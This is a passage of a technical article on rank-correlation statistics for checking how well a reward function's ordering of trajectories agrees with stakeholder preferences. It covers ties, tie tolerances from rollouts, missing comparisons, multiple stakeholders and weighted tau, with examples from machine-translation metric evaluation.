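Woodbury's observation that tau-a is the average of the ordinary tau over every way of breaking the ties has a two-line proof:

1. In a random order of tied items, each tied pair comes out either way half the time, so it adds ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0 on average, while every other pair keeps its +1 or −1.
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and N stays the same, so the average tau is (P − Q)/N, which is tau-a.

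The proof also covers ties in the stakeholder's ordering. It shows that breaking a reward function's ties at random doesn't change its tau-a on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) recommends tau-a for this reason whenever one of the models being compared predicts ties. The paper also proposes using the average of Spearman's rho under random tie-breaking, which is faster to compute than tau-a. Tau-b lacks this property. Breaking Reward 3's seven ties at random lowers its tau-b against the original strict stakeholder ordering from 0.73 to an average of 0.53, so tau-b is higher for the tied version than for random orders that contain the same information.

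Some programs break ties by adding a little random noise to the returns before ranking them. The statistic from a single draw of noise can differ a lot from the average over many draws, which the formula gives directly.

### When two estimated returns are close

The reward function usually produces too few exact ties. When outcomes depend on chance, a practitioner estimates the expected return by running the behaviour several times (each run is a rollout) and averaging the results, and two such averages are almost never equal. Muslimani and colleagues define the reward's preference by a strict inequality between expected returns, so with estimated values even a difference of a thousandth decides the order of a pair, and the next batch of rollouts may reverse it. A tolerance prevents this by treating returns as tied when they differ by less than a set amount.

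The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the estimated difference typically strays from the true one, gives a natural size for the tolerance:

1. Run each behaviour n times and record the mean return and its standard deviation s.
2. For each pair, compute SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).
3. Order the pair if the means differ by more than 2 × SE, and otherwise call it tied.

Two behaviours with equal expected returns are then ranked as different only about 5% of the time. If both behaviours run under the same random conditions, such as the same simulated traffic, the standard error should be calculated from the run-by-run differences, which usually makes it smaller. A recorded trajectory has an exact return and needs a tolerance only for rounding errors.

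Expressing the tolerance in standard errors also makes the check independent of the reward's scale, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the standard error by ten. With a fixed tolerance of half a point, dividing every reward by 100 might turn every pair into a tie.

In the earlier car example, the gamble that succeeds nine times in ten has an expected return of 4 and a standard deviation of 18, while the parked car always gets 0. With 25 rollouts the tolerance is about 7.2, so the pair will usually be tied. Ordering it correctly five times in six takes about 180 rollouts. The standard error is also misleading when no rollout crashes, which happens in 7% of batches of 25. The estimated return is then 10 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the procedure orders the pair as if the estimate were exact.

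A tie of this kind means only that the practitioner can't tell from the rollouts which return is higher. To establish that the reward function gives two behaviours effectively equal returns, the practitioner has to choose in advance a margin below which a difference doesn't matter, then check that the estimated difference plus 2 × SE is within it.

The choice of tolerance can change a coefficient substantially. Suppose each of the six drives is now a routine that the car runs 50 times in random traffic. Under Reward 1, the mean returns are 10.3 for B, 10.0 for A, 2.0 for C, 1.5 for D, −4 for E and −20 for F, and the returns for each routine have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of every difference is 0.4, so the tolerance is 0.8. The stakeholder again ties C and D, being truly indifferent between them.

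| Tolerance | P | Q | X₀ | Y₀ | Z₀ | Gamma | Tau-b | Tau-a | Tau-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0.07 |

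As the tolerance grows, tau-a, tau-b and tau-x rise and then fall. Gamma jumps to 1 as soon as the tolerance covers the gap between A and B, and stays there until no ordered pairs remain. The early rise happens because the tolerance turns Reward 1's only error into a tie. This is justified at a tolerance of 0.8, since 50 runs can't show whether Reward 1 really ranks the late arrival higher. With 800 runs the tolerance would shrink to 0.2, and the error would return if the means stayed the same.

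Treating scores within a tolerance as tied may not produce a ranking. At a tolerance of 10, A is tied with C and C with E, but A ranks above E. Urbano and Marrero mention this as an obstacle to defining coefficients with a threshold. Statistics that count pairs can still be used, but Spearman's rho can't, because it needs a ranking.

### Ties in the evaluation of translation metrics

The closest large body of experience comes from machine translation, where researchers build automatic metrics to score translations. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a shared task, a competition that tests how well these metrics agree with human raters. A metric corresponds to a reward function, and several translations of one text correspond to the trajectories.

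*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined the 2022 data, in which professional translators had marked the errors in each translation. For English to German, the human scores tied 53% of about 120,000 pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors. The metrics Metric-X and COMET-22, which output decimal numbers, tied about 1% of the pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts a language model for a score, tied 70%.

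WMT has changed its version of Kendall's tau several times. It used what amounts to gamma in 2013, Somers' D given the human order from 2014 to 2016, and tau-b in 2021 and 2022. In most of the other years since 2010, it used a version that counts a metric's tie as an error. GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b but 15th by the version that counts ties as errors. Breaking ties at random raised another metric, MaTESe, from −0.46 to about 0.15 under that version.

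Tau-b also had a loophole, because WMT computed it separately for each source text and averaged the results, dropping texts where it was undefined. A metric could therefore exclude a difficult text from its average by giving all the translations of that text the same score. MaTESe scored 0.281 and Metric-X scored 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296. Averaging tau-b over several start states can distort a reward check in the same way.

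Deutsch and colleagues proposed a tie-aware accuracy, the share of pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly ties:

accuracy = (P + Z₀) / N.

Tie-aware accuracy rewards a shared tie, as tau-x does, but penalizes a one-sided tie as much as a reversal. "Ties Matter" gives an example in which a human scores six items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two items, and another gives all six different scores in an order that never contradicts the human's. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, while tie-aware accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Ranking the first metric higher may well be right for judging translations. As a reward function, though, the first metric would be worse if higher scores are better, because an agent choosing among the six items would take the second-best one.

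Metrics with decimal scores would do badly on this accuracy because they almost never tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which tries every observed difference between two scores as the tolerance and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. A tie-aware accuracy is hard to interpret without the baseline of a constant metric, which ties every pair. On the English–German data, this baseline was 0.534 because the human raters had tied that share of pairs, and the best metric reached 0.605 after calibration.

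Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, criticise the accuracy for giving small differences as much weight as large ones. In the 2024 data, it gave sixth place out of 26 to a metric that was deliberately handicapped by scoring the translation without the original text. Their alternative correlates the sizes of the score differences and ranked that metric 16th. But it needs human scores with meaningful distances between them, which a stakeholder ordering doesn't provide.

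In 2025, WMT still used tie-calibrated accuracy for single texts (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The best metric averaged 0.558 over the 14 language pairs with human reference translations. A baseline that uses only the source text, and so must tie all translations of it, averaged 0.193, which implies that the human raters tied only about 19% of pairs. To compare whole translation systems, WMT used soft pairwise accuracy, which needs no tie tolerance (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*). It measures how closely the statistical confidence that one system is better, computed from the metric's scores, matches the confidence computed from human ratings. A similar score would suit reward functions whose expected returns are estimated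 from rollouts, but it would also need repeated human judgements.

WMT (2026) announced that it would rank metrics by their correlation with human scores from 0 to 100, for single texts and for whole systems, with details to follow. Raters see three translations side by side. In a related task on finding error-free texts, participants must submit their own score threshold with their results, so nobody can fit it to the human scores afterwards.

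### Can a tuned tolerance inflate the score?

Tie calibration picks the tolerance that gives a metric its best score on the same data used to judge it. Deutsch and colleagues considered this fair because every metric gets the same treatment. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested that claim by adding random noise to two metrics that score in coarse steps. The noise was too small to reverse any ordered pair and carried no information, so a fair test should not have rewarded it. But when the human raters tied few pairs, the noisy versions scored clearly higher. With no human ties at all, the noisy version of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last. The noise broke the metric's ties, about half of them in the right direction, and calibration could then set the tolerance near zero, whereas no tolerance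 could break the ties in the original scores.

Adding random noise to Reward 3 also raises its tie-aware accuracy against the strict stakeholder, from 8/15 (53%) to 77% on average. Its tau-a stays at 0.53 on average, which is a good reason to prefer tau-a for reward functions that produce many ties.

Tuning the tolerance also inflates tau-a. A large enough tolerance ties every pair and gives a score of 0, so the tuned tau-a is never negative, even for a reward function that reverses every pair. With three drives, a stakeholder ordering without ties, and returns drawn at random, one of the six possible orders is fully correct and scores 1. Two orders reverse one pair of neighbours. They score 0.67 if that pair has the smaller gap, because a tolerance can then tie it alone, and 0.33 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The remaining three orders score 0 once everything is tied. The tuned average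 is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6, or 0.33, while the untuned average is zero.

Choosing the tolerance on separate data helps only if the stakeholder ties a similar share of pairs in both datasets. When Deutsch and colleagues transferred a tolerance between the 2021 and 2022 data, accuracy changed by about 2% for English to German, but the tolerance did not transfer for Chinese to English, where the share of human ties went from 23% to 41%. Perrella and colleagues found that rankings became unstable when the share of ties differed between the datasets. They still prefer separate data to tuning on the test set, and suggest fixed score ranges based on what a difference in score means. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites their work as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable.

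A tolerance of two standard errors avoids the tuning problem because it depends only on the rollouts, not on the stakeholder's answers. It can still inflate the score of a reward function with few rollouts, because fewer rollouts widen the tolerance and a wide tolerance turns ranking errors into ties. Every candidate should therefore get the same number of rollouts, and the score at zero tolerance should appear next to the adjusted one. In the Reward 1 example, that means reporting a tau-b of 0.83 as well as 0.96.

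## When only some pairs have been compared, or stakeholders disagree

Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, more than most people will want to judge, so a stakeholder ordering often has gaps. A gap is different from a tie. It may mean that nobody asked about the pair, in which case the stakeholder probably has a preference that one more question would reveal. It may also mean that the stakeholder finds the two behaviours incomparable and so has no preference between them. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, liken incomparable pairs to apples and oranges.

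Slightly improving one option and asking the stakeholder to compare the pair again can distinguish an incomparable pair from a tie. Suppose the stakeholder can't rank a drive that arrives late against one that arrives on time but cuts off a cyclist. If the two were equally good, the stakeholder would prefer a late drive that arrived one minute sooner to the one that cuts off the cyclist. A stakeholder who still can't choose finds them incomparable. Recording both pairs as ties would make both late drives equal to the one that cuts off the cyclist, and therefore to each other, although the stakeholder prefers the faster late drive.

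A reward function gives every trajectory a number, so it orders or ties even the pairs a stakeholder considers incomparable, and we can't tell from the stakeholder's answers whether it should. It is best to leave these pairs out of the score and report how many there were. Pairs the stakeholder was never asked about are a bigger problem, because the reward function may rank them wrongly.

### What a score on the known pairs assumes

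TAC uses only the pairs that the stakeholder has judged. Escobedo and colleagues likewise leave out unranked items, and they distinguish two views of missing data. The ontic view, which suits incomparable pairs, treats the stated preferences as complete, so full agreement with them should score 1. The epistemic view treats them as part of a fuller ordering that nobody has seen, so the score could rise or fall once that ordering is known. This view suits pairs the stakeholder was never asked about.

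Suppose the stakeholder in the six-drive example says only that A and B are better than C and D, which are better than E and F. This settles 12 of the 15 pairs and leaves three uncompared: A and B, C and D, and E and F. A completion is a strict ordering of all six drives that agrees with the 12 settled pairs. Each of the other three pairs can be ordered in two ways, so there are eight completions.

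| Reward function | P | Q | X₀ | Tau-a, known pairs | Tau-b, gaps as ties | Tau-a, gaps as ties | Tau-a, all completions | Tau-a, original ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1 and 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Reward 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Rewards 4 and 5 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.47 | 0.33 |

On the known pairs, TAC equals tau-a for every reward here except Reward 3, which gets 0.82 because of its ties.

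A score on the known pairs equals the score on all pairs only if the reward function does equally well on the rest. Reward 1 does worse on the rest because its one error is between A and B. Reward 3 ties all three unasked pairs, so its tau-a over all pairs stays below the 0.67 it gets on the known pairs, however the missing preferences are filled in. The unasked pairs here are neighbours in the ordering, which are the easiest pairs for a reward function to get wrong. Missing comparisons in practice will often follow this pattern because, as Muslimani and colleagues note, people may struggle to choose between very similar trajectories.

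Treating the uncompared pairs as ties gives Reward 1 a tau-a of 0.80, the average over the eight completions. That is a reasonable single guess, but it doesn't show that tau-a spans a range of 0.40 across those completions.

### When to report bounds

If U is the number of unasked pairs that the reward function orders, and N is the number of all pairs, tau-a over the completions must lie between

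(P − Q − U)/N and (P − Q + U)/N.

These bounds are worth reporting whenever the unasked pairs have answers that could change the decision. Those answers would not change a choice between Rewards 1 and 4, whose ranges don't overlap. When most pairs are missing, the bounds are too wide to be much use. If only 15 of 66 pairs are known and a reward function gets all 15 right, its agreement could be anywhere from −0.55 to 1. Even if the function has no ties and no known errors, the lower bound is above zero only when more than half of the pairs are known. With fewer, asking about more pairs is better than reporting bounds. If the pairs to ask about were chosen at random, a sampling interval will usually be narrower than the bounds.

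One candidate may be clearly better than another even when their ranges overlap. A reward with the order B > C > A > D > E > F reverses one known pair and ranges from 0.47 to 0.87, overlapping Reward 1's range of 0.60 to 1. But the two rewards order all three unasked pairs the same way, so Reward 1 scores 0.13 higher in every completion. It is therefore better to bound the difference between two candidates directly, since only the unasked pairs that they treat differently can change it.

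Cutbill and Tabri (2022) are more pessimistic about worst-case bounds in *The Impossibility of Testing for Dependence Using Kendall's τ Under Missing Data*. They study tau between two continuous quantities in a population, with values missing for unknown reasons, and prove that their bounds always include zero. However, their bounds stay wide even when almost nothing is missing. If 1% of observations are incomplete, about 98% of random pairs are still complete, and if tau is 0.9 on those pairs, the overall tau can't be below 0.86. Counting pairs directly avoids this problem, which is why Reward 1's lower bound of 0.60 is informative.

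### Distances between partial rankings

Theory on partial rankings gives similar ranges but starts from the Kendall distance d, which equals Q for two strict orderings. As with tau-x, the corresponding correlation is 1 − 2d/N, a special case of a conversion in Henzgen and Hüllermeier's *Weighting by Tying* (2023).

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, wanted to compare search engines by their first k results. An item on a list ranks above any item missing from it, so many pairs have a known order even when a list lacks one of the items. If both items are on one list and neither is on the other, the pair's order in the second list is unknown. Each such pair adds a penalty p between 0 and 1, while a reversed pair adds 1.

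Suppose the stakeholder names only the three best drives, A, B and C, and Reward 5's top three are A, E and D. Four pairs are reversed, because the stakeholder puts B and C above D and E while Reward 5 does the opposite. Reward 5's list doesn't give the order of B and C, and the stakeholder's doesn't give the order of D and E. These two pairs add p each, so the distance is 4 + 2p.

Fagin and colleagues prove that p = 0, which they call optimistic, gives the smallest distance over all completions of the two lists, and that p = ½, which they call neutral, gives the average. The neutral distance also equals the Hausdorff distance, a worst-case measure defined as the farthest that any completion of either list can be from the closest completion of the other. In a reward check, only the stakeholder's list has gaps, because the returns give a full order. In the example, Reward 5 puts B above C,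 as the stakeholder does, so only the order of D and E remains open.

For full rankings with ties, Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give two short formulas:

- Distance with penalty p: d = Q + p(X₀ + Y₀)
- Hausdorff distance: d = Q + max(X₀, Y₀)

Entering the three unasked pairs as stakeholder ties gives Reward 1 a distance of 3p. The coefficient is then 1 at p = 0 (the best completion), 0.80 at p = ½ (the average over completions) and 0.60 at p = 1 (the worst completion). The Hausdorff distance is 3, which corresponds to the worst completion. For top-k lists, the Hausdorff distance equalled the neutral value, at p = ½, because both lists have the same number of open pairs, so the larger number is half their sum.

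The formulas are less suitable when the reward function itself has ties. At p = 1, Reward 3 gets 0.47, although every completion gives it 0.53, because the penalty treats its four one-sided ties as if their order were unknown too. At p = 0 it gets a perfect 1, and so does a constant reward. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports that the measure is a metric only for p from ½ to 1, and is not a distance at p = 0. Fagin and four co-authors (2006) proved that several metrics for partial rankings are within constant multiples of each other. This helps with designing algorithms, but it doesn't determine which score to report. The distances at p = ½ and p = 1 differ by at most a factor of two, yet they give Reward 1 coefficients of 0.80 and 0.60.

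### When a whole trajectory is missing

The open pairs may also depend on each other. Suppose the stakeholder ranks A, B, C, E and F but never watches D. Five pairs are still open, but D can go in only six places, so there are six completions instead of the 32 that five independent pairs would allow. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) calls the complete orderings that fit an incomplete one its linear extensions, and treats the incomplete ranking as a complete one from which some process has dropped items.

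Reward 4 has P = 6 and Q = 4 on the known pairs, so the simple bounds are −0.20 and 0.47. The true range is −0.07 to 0.33 over the six places D could take in the stakeholder's ordering. Reward 4 puts D below F and above E, but the stakeholder puts E above F, so no place for D agrees with both of Reward 4's comparisons.

Averaging over the six places gives 0.18, while counting each unasked pair as half right gives 0.13. The results differ because D ranks below A in five of the six places. Using the average therefore means assuming that a drive nobody watched is probably worse than the best one, which is plausible, but the stakeholder didn't say it.

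*Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) uses such an average to define a distance between two partial orders, and points out that an incomplete order then has a positive distance from itself. For example, if two people gave the three-level answer above, each of the three open pairs would be ordered differently in half of the combinations. The average distance would be 1.5 and the coefficient 0.80, even though their answers were identical.

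Exact bounds and averages are hard to compute for large partial orders. Brandenburg and colleagues show that the best and worst completions are quick to find when the gaps form levels, as in the three-level answer. For general partial orders, the problems are NP-complete and coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Counting linear extensions is also hard, so *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* recommends sampling them.

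This rarely matters at the size of a typical reward check. A program can build the ordering from the top, one trajectory at a time, and store only the best score for each set of trajectories already placed. With twelve trajectories, there are only 4,096 such sets.

*Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data* (2025) bounds the footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves. This indirectly bounds the Kendall distance, which is at least half the smallest possible footrule and at most the largest. For Reward 4 with D missing, the footrule is 10 wherever D is placed, so the coefficient lies between −0.33 and 0.33, a wider range than the direct calculation gives.

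### Easy pairs and implied pairs

Which pairs the stakeholder judges can matter as much as how many. Reward 5 ranks drive A first and drive F last, as the stakeholder does, so it correctly orders all nine pairs that include A or F. It scores 1 on those nine pairs, −0.67 on the six pairs among B, C, D and E, and 0.33 on all 15 together.

If a reward function orders all the easy pairs correctly and does no better than chance on the rest, its expected score equals the share of easy pairs, so it would average 0.9 on a test where 90% of the pairs are easy. Adding several obvious crashes to a set of ordinary drives raises that share, because every ordinary drive forms an easy pair with every crash.

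Easy pairs are still worth including. Most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested failed an easy comparison between a crash and a parked car. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with clearly different behaviour, because examples from one narrow region may miss faults elsewhere. People also judge clearly different trajectories more reliably. But varied behaviour tends to produce easy pairs, so close ones have to be added deliberately. Choosing the pairs before seeing how any candidate scores prevents selective testing, and scoring easy and close pairs separately shows which kind the agreement comes from.

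If the stakeholder prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity implies a preference for A over C, so there is no need to ask about that pair. Adding every implied pair is called taking the transitive closure. Five questions about neighbouring drives, from A against B to E against F, determine all 15 pairs. On the five answers alone, Rewards 1 and 4 both score 0.60, because each gets one wrong. After closure they score 0.87 and 0.33, because Reward 4 ranks the crash first and closure adds four more pairs in which that is wrong.

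Muslimani and colleagues assume that the stakeholder's preferences are transitive, but their formula uses only the recorded pairs, so pairs implied by transitivity count only if someone adds them. Adding them can turn one mistaken answer into several.

When people judge pairs separately, their answers may form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Taking the transitive closure would then put A both above and below C. Any reward function will get at least one of these three pairs wrong or tie some of them, so its tau-a on them can't exceed 0.33. Cycles may come from carelessness or from judging different pairs by different criteria. In either case, no single ordering can match all the answers, so the best attainable score should be reported alongside the reward function's own.

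The problem can't show up in some datasets. In a later study by Muslimani and colleagues, one expert judged 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated moon landing. If each clip appeared in only one pair, transitive closure would add no comparisons and no cycle could appear.

### Several stakeholders

Groups can produce cycles even when every member is consistent. Suppose three stakeholders rank the late arrival (B), the parked car (C) and the drive that turns back (D):

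- The first prefers B to C to D.
- The second prefers C to D to B.
- The third prefers D to B to C.

Two of the three stakeholders prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B. These majority preferences form a loop, usually called a Condorcet cycle.

One standard way to merge rankings is to choose the ordering with the highest average correlation with all of them. Here the three stakeholders' own orderings tie for the highest average, 0.11, so the merged ranking would be one stakeholder's ordering. A reward function that matches it perfectly would score 1 against the merged ranking but −0.33 against each of the other two stakeholders' orderings.

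Merging can hide disagreement even without a cycle. If two stakeholders share an ordering and a third holds its exact reverse, the merged ranking is the majority's. A reward function that matches it scores 1 against the merged ranking but −1 against the third person, who might be the pedestrian. Scoring the reward function against each stakeholder separately, and reporting the lowest score as well as the average, would show this disagreement. A merged ranking is more useful when people share a goal and differ mostly by mistake, because merging then cancels some of the errors.

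Pooling everyone's comparisons into one dataset also gives the most influence to whoever judges the most pairs. In an example from Escobedo and colleagues, ten judges each compare one pair out of five items, and all ten answers fit the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An eleventh judge ranks all five items in reverse and so supplies half of the 20 comparisons. The two orderings that agree best with the pooled comparisons have correlations of −0.2 and −0.6 with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

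Escobedo and colleagues fix this by dividing each person's total by the number of pairs that person ranked. A reward function with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 would get ten of the pooled comparisons right and ten wrong, for a score of 0. Scoring it against each judge separately and averaging the results gives 10/11 − 1/11, or 0.82. TAC should likewise be computed for each stakeholder before averaging. Muslimani and colleagues left the case of several domain experts to future work.

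### How much agreement is possible?

When people disagree, no reward function can score 1 against all of them, so a score needs a yardstick. Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, measures how far a group of complete rankings agree. For m people and n items without ties, add up the ranks each item receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

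W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every item has the same rank total, as in the three-person cycle. With m people, the average Spearman's rho over all pairs of people is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, so a W of 0.33 among three people is no better than chance.

Suppose three stakeholders rank six drives from best to worst as ABCDEF, ACDBEF and BACDFE. The rank totals for A to F are 4, 7, 8, 11, 16 and 17, so S = 133.5 and W = 0.85. The average rho between two stakeholders is 0.77 and the average tau is 0.64.

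W describes agreement within the group, so the highest average score a reward function can reach has to be calculated separately, by counting pairs. The three people agree on 11 of the 15 pairs and split two to one on the other four. A reward function that follows the majority gains 1 on each unanimous pair and an average of ⅓ on each split pair, for a maximum of (11 + 4/3)/15, or 0.82. The ordering ABCDEF reaches this maximum. Reward 1 scores 0.87, 0.60 and 0.87 against the three people, and its average of 0.78 is close to the maximum. If the majority preferences formed a cycle, the attainable maximum would be lower than this count suggests.

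The maximum of 0.82 is well above the 0.64 average between two stakeholders. A reward function in the middle of a group can agree with its members more than they agree with each other, so agreement between stakeholders is a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

Similarly, suppose one person judges the same pairs twice, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a mistake. The two sets of answers match on 82% of pairs on average, a tau of 0.64. A reward function that captured the person's real preferences would match either set on 90% of pairs on average, a tau of 0.80, which is the square root of 0.64. If mistakes are more common on close pairs, the square root of the tau between the two sets is an upper limit on that reward function's expected tau.

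## Weighted correlations that count errors near the top for more

Rewards 4 and 5 both have a tau of 0.33, although Reward 4 ranks the crash first and Reward 5 ranks the punctual arrival first. Tau can't separate them because it counts every pair equally. A weighted tau gives each pair its own weight and replaces the counts of pairs with sums of weights:

τ_w = (P_w − Q_w) / N_w.

P_w, Q_w and N_w are the total weights of the concordant pairs, the discordant pairs and all pairs, respectively. If every weight is 1, the result is tau-a. Usually the weights fall with rank, so an error among the top items lowers the coefficient more than the same error at the bottom. Without ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − 2Q_w/N_w, so it is enough to add up the weights of the discordant pairs.

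A reward check compares two rankings, and a drive can be at the top of one and the bottom of the other. The first examples below take the weights from the stakeholder's ranking, which seems the natural choice but works badly for a reward like Reward 4.

### Multiplying or adding

Shieh (1998), in *A weighted Kendall's tau statistic*, proposed an early version of this coefficient. The purpose, according to Vigna, was to compare software packages for structural engineering, where agreement on the most important variables matters most. Each rank i has a weight v_i, and the weight of a pair is the product of its members' weights:

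w_ij = v_i × v_j.

The ranks come from a reference ranking, as Henzgen and Hüllermeier point out, so exchanging the two lists can change the result.

Suppose the stakeholder's ordering is the reference and each drive's weight is 1/rank. The punctual and late arrivals (A and B) then have a pair weight of 1 × 1/2 = 0.50. The punctual arrival and the crash (A and F) have a pair weight of 1 × 1/6 = 0.17, the same as the late arrival and the parked car (B and C). Reversing the best and worst drives therefore lowers the score no more than swapping second and third place. In a list of 1,000 trajectories, it would lower the score about as much as swapping numbers 31 and 32. With these weights, Reward 4 scores 0.66, while Reward 1, whose only error is putting the late arrival above the punctual one, scores 0.56.

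Vigna adds the weights instead, partly because products make an exchange between the first and last items almost worthless. The additive hyperbolic weights are

w_ij = 1/r_i + 1/r_j,

where r_i and r_j are the ranks of the two items, starting from 1. The pair A and F now has a weight of 1.17, against 1.50 for A and B and 0.83 for B and C. Each drive belongs to five pairs, so N_w = 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 12.25. Reward 1 reverses only A and B and scores 1 − 2 × 1.5/12.25, or 0.76. Reward 2, which swaps the crash and the scraped wall, scores 0.94.

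Adding the two items' weights also makes it easy to compare only the top k places. Every item below place k gets a weight of zero, and a pair with one item in the top k still counts because it keeps that item's weight. Multiplying the weights would give that pair a weight of zero.

Vigna handles ties as tau-b does. If X_w is the weight of the pairs tied only by the reward function and Y_w the weight of those tied only by the stakeholder, then

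τ_w = (P_w − Q_w) / √((P_w + Q_w + X_w)(P_w + Q_w + Y_w)).

For Reward 3, which gives points only for arriving, the concordant pairs weigh 7.9. Its score is 7.9/√(7.9 × 12.25) = 0.80, up from a plain tau-b of 0.73. Dividing by the full 12.25, as tau-a would, gives 0.64, up from 0.53. Both scores rise because six of the seven ties are among the four lowest drives, where pairs weigh less. The tie between the parked car and the crash has a third of the weight of the tie between the two arrivals. Failing to tell parking from crashing is surely more worrying than failing to tell the two arrivals apart, so the weighting discounts the wrong tie.

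### How fast should the weights fall?

Vigna compared hyperbolic weights with two alternatives. If r is the rank counted from zero, the documentation of Vigna's own software, LAW's *Class WeightedTau*, gives them as:

- logarithmic: 1/ln(r + e)
- hyperbolic: 1/(r + 1)
- quadratic: 1/(r + 1)²

The test data were five importance scores for about four million English Wikipedia pages, all computed from the links between pages. Four of the scores (indegree, which counts incoming links, PageRank, Katz's index and harmonic centrality) rank much the same well-known pages in their top 20. The fifth, closeness, ranks obscure pages there because it gives very high values to pages that are almost cut off from the rest.

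| Scores compared | Plain tau | Logarithmic | Hyperbolic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indegree and PageRank | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Indegree and harmonic centrality | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Indegree and closeness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Logarithmic weights stayed within 0.01 of plain tau for every pair of scores, so they add almost nothing. Quadratic weights gave 1.00 for every pair among the four sensible scores, because only the top of the list still counted. The sum of 1/r² never exceeds about 1.64, however long the list, so pairs that include the top page have about 61% of the total weight. The sum of 1/r keeps growing with the list, and on four million pages those pairs have about 6%.

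Closeness and harmonic centrality show why plain tau can mislead. They agree almost exactly on the 89% of pages reachable from the main body of Wikipedia, but closeness misplaces the other 11%. Their plain tau is 0.92, the highest in the comparison, but their hyperbolic tau is 0.28. Like Reward 4, closeness orders most items correctly and puts bad ones at the top.

Hyperbolic weights also gave a correlation of 0.65 between closeness and PageRank, which looked like a mistake because closeness scored below 0.3 with every other measure. Vigna traced the value to small groups of pages, unreachable from the main body, that both measures rank far too highly. This is some evidence that the statistic picks up real features of the lists.

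Still, Vigna judged the results by reading lists of top pages and calls this evidence unavoidably anecdotal. Stakeholders will also rank far fewer than four million trajectories. Plots of all orderings of 12 items, a more realistic number, supported the same conclusion, that logarithmic weights stay too close to tau and quadratic weights move too far from it. There is no agreed standard for the weights. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), whose method has to put the best few models in the right order, lists 1/rank, 1/rank² and a step that counts only the top one or three as possible weights.

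### AP correlation

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, objected that Shieh's method requires arbitrary weights chosen in advance. Their AP correlation takes its weights from average precision, a common measure of how well a search engine puts relevant documents first. It has a simple interpretation as a random experiment on a tested list and a true ranking:

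1. Pick any item on the tested list except the top one.
2. Pick one of the items above it on that list.
3. Check whether the true ranking puts the two in the same order.

If p′ is the probability that the order is the same, AP correlation is τ_ap = 2p′ − 1. Plain tau comes from the same experiment with a pair drawn from anywhere in the list. As a formula,

p′ = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1), for i from 2 to n,

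where C(i) is the number of items above place i that belong above the item in that place.

In a reward check, the tested list is the reward function's ordering. Reward 4 orders the drives F, A, B, C, D, E. The only drive above A is F, the crash, which should be below it, so A's share is 0. B has two drives above it, and only one belongs there, so its share is 1/2. The shares for C, D and E are 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The average of the five shares is 0.543, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random order, and τ_ap is 0.09. The same calculation gives a τ_ap of 0.60 for Reward 1, 0.92 for Reward 2 and 0.33 for Reward 5.

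Vigna shows that AP correlation is also a weighted tau, in which each pair has weight 1/(i − 1), where i is the rank of the lower-ranked item. For each item below the top, the pairs it forms with the items above it have equal weights that sum to 1.

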